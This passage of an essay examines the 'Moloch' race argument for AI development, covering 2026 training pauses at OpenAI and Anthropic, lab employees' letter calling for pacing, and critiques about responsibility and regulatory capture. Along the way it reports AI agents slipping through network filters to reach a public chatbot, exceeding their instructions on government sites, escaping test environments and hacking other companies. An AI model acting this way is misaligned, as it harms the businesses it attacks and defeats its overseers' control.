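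On 18 August OpenAI explained its approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the incident and early signs that its coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

A second halt followed in September, after an agent in a test environment used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and decided not to restart the run involved. It was also reviewing agents that had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer (Condon, *OpenAI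 pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Days later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

A leading lab can therefore stop on its own, which a crude version of the Moloch argument would not predict. But these halts were for repairs. Even a selfish lab would want to fix a model that breaks into other companies before going on, because such a model is a danger to the lab that trained it. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services kept running during the September halt, and OpenAI launched Astra between the two halts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, classed Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking abilities and promised stronger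 safeguards for the release. Ten days later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

Not all the other labs stopped when OpenAI did, although *Coordinated Pausing* would have required them to. Anthropic paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, 北京商报 reports, but it did so after its own models had escaped from external test environments.

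Anthropic later provided a harder test when it delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

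The delay was a real sacrifice, and Anthropic made it without a promise from anyone else. But the company was in a strong position, since commentators thought it was winning the race. It is also a public benefit corporation, which may give its managers more freedom than the executives in Tegmark's argument have. The delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a less careful rival were about to overtake it. Under its other new measure, which is smaller still, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

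### Asking to be slowed down together

Many people inside the labs think unilateral restraint won't go much further. On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by early August.

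The AI workers made a modest request. They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI backed the effort in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Many of the 70 public comments in the copied list make the Moloch argument, though none uses the word. At least two mention a "race to the bottom", and an OpenAI researcher feared an international race that no nation would win, which is close to Tegmark's suicide race. Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but some signatories seem to have an assurance game in mind. A Google engineer wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs see that the others want to slow down too. If that is right, the letter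 itself was a small part of the remedy, because the labs learned something about one another from it.

Amodei, who had signed the letter, set out a plan in September. Anthropic would start on its own with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He said some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and need government support. A Google researcher who also signed had named antitrust rules as one obstacle.

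Altman and Musk responded favourably, as Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Days earlier, Altman had raised at a staff meeting the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called for collective action by the labs, together with government intervention.

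Their agreement is what one would expect in an assurance game, but they gave up nothing and accepted no limits by agreeing. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together on pacing without waiting.

Amodei uses the terms "race to the bottom" and "race to the top". He also rejects the remedy Tegmark drew from similar reasoning. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies continue training but take enough time to make each model safe.

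### Who benefits from pacing

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Trent wrote that slowing frontier AI development "functions like a moat". In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allowed that the labs may be sincere but argued that extra time would also help them strategically. Karpf agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but concluded that the industry should not police itself.

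The fact that the labs would benefit is weak evidence against the plan, because any successful escape from a Moloch trap leaves the competitors better off. But a cartel also benefits its members, so the test is whether the rules make the public safer or merely keep newcomers out. Outside evaluators with real access would burden Anthropic too, whereas a speed limit that only the current leaders could comply with would deserve suspicion.

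The proposals are hard to judge more closely because they remain so vague. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. Amodei's November essay partly addressed this by proposing laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance.

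In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, Condon reported. By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would set up a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Such a law would relieve American labs of the fear that a domestic rival will exploit their caution, but not of the same fear about a Chinese one. It may also come late. Most measures in one proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start, while Amodei warned in September that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

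## Does the framing hide who is responsible?

All these remedies require particular people, such as executives, investors and legislators, to act. Some critics think that talk of Moloch makes it harder to hold those people to account, because it shifts the blame to a game that nobody designed.

### Moloch and capitalism

In May 2023, after listening to Tegmark's interview with Fridman, the sociologist Mark Carrigan complained in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...* that Tegmark "simply refuses to talk about capitalism". Carrigan expected Tegmark to explain competition between companies using political economy, which studies how ownership and power shape markets, or at least ordinary economics, but heard a "folkloric notion" instead.

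This misdescribes the interview, in which Tegmark spoke of "exactly the capitalist Moloch" and blamed an economy that optimises only for profit. Carrigan partly concedes this when he writes that Tegmark sometimes uses Moloch as a synonym for capitalist competition. The definition Carrigan quotes, of a race towards a goal that "guarantees our destruction", doesn't seem to be Tegmark's. It matches word for word one that the blogger Daniel Miessler (2023) had published in April, in *Moloch*, after hearing Tegmark on the same podcast. Miessler offered it as his own attempt because he could find very few definitions.

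Boeree also discusses capitalism, but her view of it shifts. In her TED talk, she said the problem was not solely capitalism but something deeper, in game theory. In the Clearer Thinking interview, released a few weeks later, she credited capitalism with creating more prosperity than any other system, but said its "fatal flaw" is that it squeezes everything into a single measure. This felt to her like the root cause, though she wasn't certain. She and Schmachtenberger had already discussed capitalism in a chapter of their March 2023 conversation. According to an anonymous summary, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, they described the global economy as a misaligned superintelligence that turns labour, ideas and natural resources into capital.

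Arms races are good evidence for Boeree's claim that the fault lies deeper. The Soviet Union had no shareholders and still built tens of thousands of warheads, and a race between the American and Chinese governments could outlast any reform of company law. But by her account, some of the pressure on the labs comes from investors with short-term goals, and that pressure depends on who owns a company and what the owners can demand. A lab without such investors might still fear its rivals, but it would have one less reason to hurry.

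A narrower version of Carrigan's complaint therefore still holds. A table of payoffs can show why each lab hurries, but it can't answer a political economist's next questions, such as who collects the profits and who has the power to block new rules.

His other charge is that Tegmark treats Moloch as a real force in society rather than an allegory. He quotes a line from the interview about Moloch tricking people so cleverly that "we still have no choice but to fall for it". Boeree has said that she doesn't think Moloch has agency or is a real demon. A simple check is to take the name out of the sentence. "Moloch made the lab cut its safety tests" can become "the lab cut its safety tests because it expected a rival to release first", which is an ordinary claim that evidence could refute. Taking the demon out of the line about the trick leaves only the assertion that nobody has a choice, which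 is the part most in need of an argument.

### Players and the game

Boeree closed her TED talk with the advice "Don't hate the players, change the game", which is also the motto of her podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*. She said in the talk that the real enemy is Moloch, not any chief executive or company. She had been just as forgiving about social media in 2022. When Lex Fridman said on his podcast that people imagine Mark Zuckerberg pulling everyone's strings, she replied that Zuckerberg was "at the mercy of this, like everyone else" and just trying to do his best.

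Zuckerberg is a poor example of a helpless player. He controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its investors can't replace him, and his company writes the rules that decide which posts succeed on its platforms. Influencers who want likes on Instagram have to follow those rules, but Meta can change them. A few minutes earlier, Boeree had said that, ideally, the founders would have run simulations of how different algorithms would affect society. She excused them because a new company has investors to please, bills to pay and little money for research. That is a fair excuse for a start-up, but a much weaker one for the company Meta has since become.

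Boeree's best defence is that she does criticise the players. On Ground Truths she called the problem with AI "twofold", meaning the trap and the mindset of the people building the technology. She quoted a chief executive saying of a competitor, "I want people to know we made them dance." It reminded her of her early twenties, when she was learning poker and wanted to get her opponents by the throat. She thinks this attitude is useful at a card table, where everyone has chosen to play and outsiders come to little harm, but alarming in someone who is building AGI. Even so, she wouldn't name the man in the talk or on the podcast, a small courtesy that is odd from someone who wants her villain to have a name and a face. Topol's page identifies him as Satya Nadella of Microsoft, speaking about Google.

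In her TED talk, Boeree also asked leaders to acknowledge the dangers of their technology and be willing to sacrifice their own success for the greater good. She told Greenberg that there are two ways out of a trap: somebody redesigns the rules, or the players realise where their actions lead and "take a small personal hit". She offered the end of slavery as a possible example of the second, because in many cultures people seemed to decide that it was wrong and gave it up even though they lost out. Greenberg pointed out that ending it in the United States took force.

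Boeree's account of how traps begin also leaves room for blame. She said it often takes a few people selfish enough to do the harmful thing first, and then the others find it very hard to resist. On this view, the people who start a race deserve more blame than those who join it to keep up.

Boeree's support for gossip is difficult to reconcile with her slogan. She told Greenberg that communities naturally punish selfish behaviour, that gossip is a "very powerful anti-Moloch tool", and that such pressure from below is probably among the most promising solutions. Miessler reports that Tegmark also lists gossip among his "anti-molochs", along with the legal system and regulation. But gossip works by identifying who behaved badly. If the public does not blame the players, it gives up that punishment, and the players have less reason to avoid cutting corners.

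The slogan makes more sense as a warning that replacing one chief executive won't fix much, because the successor will face the same pressures. Boeree says that people caught in a trap need "just the right amount" of guilt and responsibility, so that they act instead of freezing. A single measure can also both blame players and change the game. Her host on Hear This Idea remarked that a customer who gets food poisoning at McDonald's knows whom to sue, but that it is unclear who is liable when one company leases an AI model to another. A liability rule would settle who is responsible and make carelessness more expensive.

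### "If I don't, someone else will"

On the same podcast, Boeree described a Moloch trap as a case where "if you don't do it, someone else will, so you do it anyway". That may correctly explain what people do, but they also use it as a justification. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined that justification in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would otherwise take it.

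Glover's best-known example has a hundred armed bandits and a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit eats one villager's lunch, each has plainly done harm. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can claim to have made no difference because no villager can notice the loss of a single bean. Glover argues that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the total harm, even if no one can perceive that share, since each has taken a hundred beans, the same amount as one lunch.

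This fits the engineers at a lab better than the lab itself. One engineer among thousands may add too little to notice, but the engineer's share is still more than zero. A lab usually argues that a rival would build the same system anyway. If that were strictly true, people who judge actions only by their results would have to accept the argument. Glover also considered a stricter attitude, taken from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me. For someone with that attitude, it doesn't matter what a rival would do.

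Even judged by results, the excuse that a rival would build the same system anyway is weaker than it sounds, because the rival may take longer. Amodei thought a delay of six weeks very substantial. If a lab's withdrawal would delay a dangerous system by three months, staying in the race takes away three months that other people could have used to prepare. A careful lab can answer that its replacement would be more reckless. Sometimes that will be true, but every lab can make the same claim about every other, and those claims can't all be true.

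The excuse also fits poorly with Boeree's account of AI. It works best for her cattle farmers at the edge of the Amazon, because if one farmer spares a stretch of forest and a neighbour clears it, the forest is no better off. But in Boeree's telling, every new lab made all the labs hurry, so a founder who enters the race speeds up the others rather than just taking another lab's place. Anyone who accepts the Moloch argument about AI should be suspicious of a founder who offers this excuse.

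### How much choice the labs have

Whether competitive pressure excuses a company also depends on how strong the pressure is. In his 2019 essay "Moloch Hasn't Won", Mowshowitz asked why the world still contains so much that people value if competition destroys whatever doesn't help anyone win. His answer, developed in later essays, was that competition is rarely perfect. Under perfect competition, many similar firms earn just enough to survive, and one that spends money on anything its customers won't pay for goes bankrupt. Real firms usually have some slack, which they can spend on safety if they choose.

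In a comment that Hear This Idea reproduced in its show notes, the writer Gwern argues that corporations face only "the weakest forms of natural selection" because they can't copy themselves reliably. A fitter strain of the COVID virus drives the others to extinction, but no especially well-run corporation has ever taken over most of the business world. Good and bad companies coexist for decades. If so many inefficient companies can survive, a cautious one should be able to survive too.

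Frontier labs are even further from perfect competition than most companies. There are few of them, they have raised enormous sums, and Google can pay for its AI research with profits from its other businesses. Greenberg mentioned Apple's stand on user privacy as an example of how much this can matter. Apple could take that stand because privacy rules hurt its competitors' business and not its own.

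A race can be intense with only two competitors. The Cold War superpowers were far from perfect competition, yet Boeree thinks they had to arm. The size of the prize and the fear of losing it drive such a race. A rich lab could survive coming second, but its leaders may race anyway if they believe that first place decides everything. The pressure then comes partly from a belief, which could be mistaken. Boeree also cites Argentina, which had reasons to build nuclear weapons but decided not to, accepting a short-term risk.

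Gwern's point may also weaken as AI improves. Boeree agreed with her host that human limits are largely why companies become less efficient as they grow, and that AI systems might not share those limits. A successful company would also be much easier to copy if most of it were software. Selection among companies could then become far stronger, leaving less room for conscience.

Much currently depends on whether leaders lack the will or the power to slow down. A game theorist who replied to Boeree's forum post *TED talk on Moloch and AI* approved of nearly everything in the talk except her call for leaders willing to flip Moloch's playbook, because it made willingness sound like the key thing. The commenter guessed that how free leaders are to stop playing, and what they would lose by stopping, matter more than willingness, or perhaps matter in combination with it. In practice, Boeree urges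 companies to compete on safety, while the commenter wants to create conditions in which they can.

The best-known test of a chief executive's position came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and he returned. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, concludes that the episode was about profit and never about saving humanity.

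The episode shows that a chief executive with the support of the staff and the main funder is hard to remove, which weakens the claim that leaders must race or lose their jobs. But O'Sullivan adds that Microsoft wanted Altman because Altman wanted rapid progress. A chief executive who had proposed a long pause might have had fewer defenders. Anthropic's unprompted delay in 2026 is better evidence that leaders have a choice, though Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and so risked less by delaying.

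When executives say they can't slow down, they usually mean they would lose more than they are willing to give up. The loss may be large enough to excuse them. But that depends on the particular company's cash, lead and investors, and the company should have to support its claim with figures.

### Talking a race into existence

In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race carries risks even if no race is under way. Governments and companies that hear their rivals are racing may cut corners on safety and become less willing to cooperate, which helps create the race being described. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested looking for other ways to describe AI development that encourage collaboration.

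O'Sullivan describes a similar loop, driven largely by money. Investors back AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies where they think the future is being built, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own leading companies. Other kinds of AI research are left short of resources. Each company justifies its haste by pointing to competitors who might be less careful, until, as he puts it, "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness."

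How much the rhetoric matters depends on which game the labs are playing. It changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab races regardless of what it hears about the others. But in an assurance game, a lab that was willing to wait will start racing once enough people convince it that waiting is hopeless. The objection therefore applies most strongly to Boeree's reluctant chief executive.

Miessler's post shows how easily the argument turns into fatalism. He writes that the whole world has to stop together and probably won't. Even if the West wanted to stop, he says, "we know China and Russia won't", so the West won't either. He gives no evidence about what China or Russia would do, but an official who believed him would see no point in asking them.

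Boeree and Tegmark generally draw the opposite conclusion. Both describe the trap to argue for coordination, and Tegmark's claim that nobody can win gives each side a reason to stop. They also didn't invent the competition, and it would be hard to end without discussing it. But the wording matters, because hearing that everyone is racing gives competitors a reason to speed up, while hearing that most of them would rather stop gives them a reason to negotiate, provided it is true. The lab employees who signed the July 2026 letter were telling one another something close to the second message.

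O'Sullivan criticizes much more than the Moloch image. He thinks that talk of superintelligence in general turns questions about corporate accountability, lost jobs and biased algorithms into abstract puzzles, and makes the companies look like indispensable guardians. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp object that people who assume AGI is coming treat it as a fixed constraint on policy rather than as an outcome that governments can promote or avoid. They add that worrying about extinction is comfortable for companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't.

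A reader could accept all of this and still find Moloch useful, since competition may also explain why a company neglects biased algorithms or overworks its warehouse staff. People who fear an AI catastrophe can also dislike talk of a race, as does Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

The objection that catastrophic risks are comfortable worries for the labs doesn't apply to Tegmark, because a pause or a ban on superintelligence would cost them far more than the human rights impact assessments that AlgorithmWatch is developing. Catastrophe and accountability also overlap. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked other companies, the incident was an early case of lost control, and it also raised the question of what a company owes to the businesses it harms.

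O'Sullivan's criticism is stronger against executives who cite a rival's recklessness to justify their own speed. They describe the same trap as Tegmark but conclude that they had better win, since nobody else will stop. The public can test their sincerity by asking whether they support enforceable limits on their own company as well as on its rivals.
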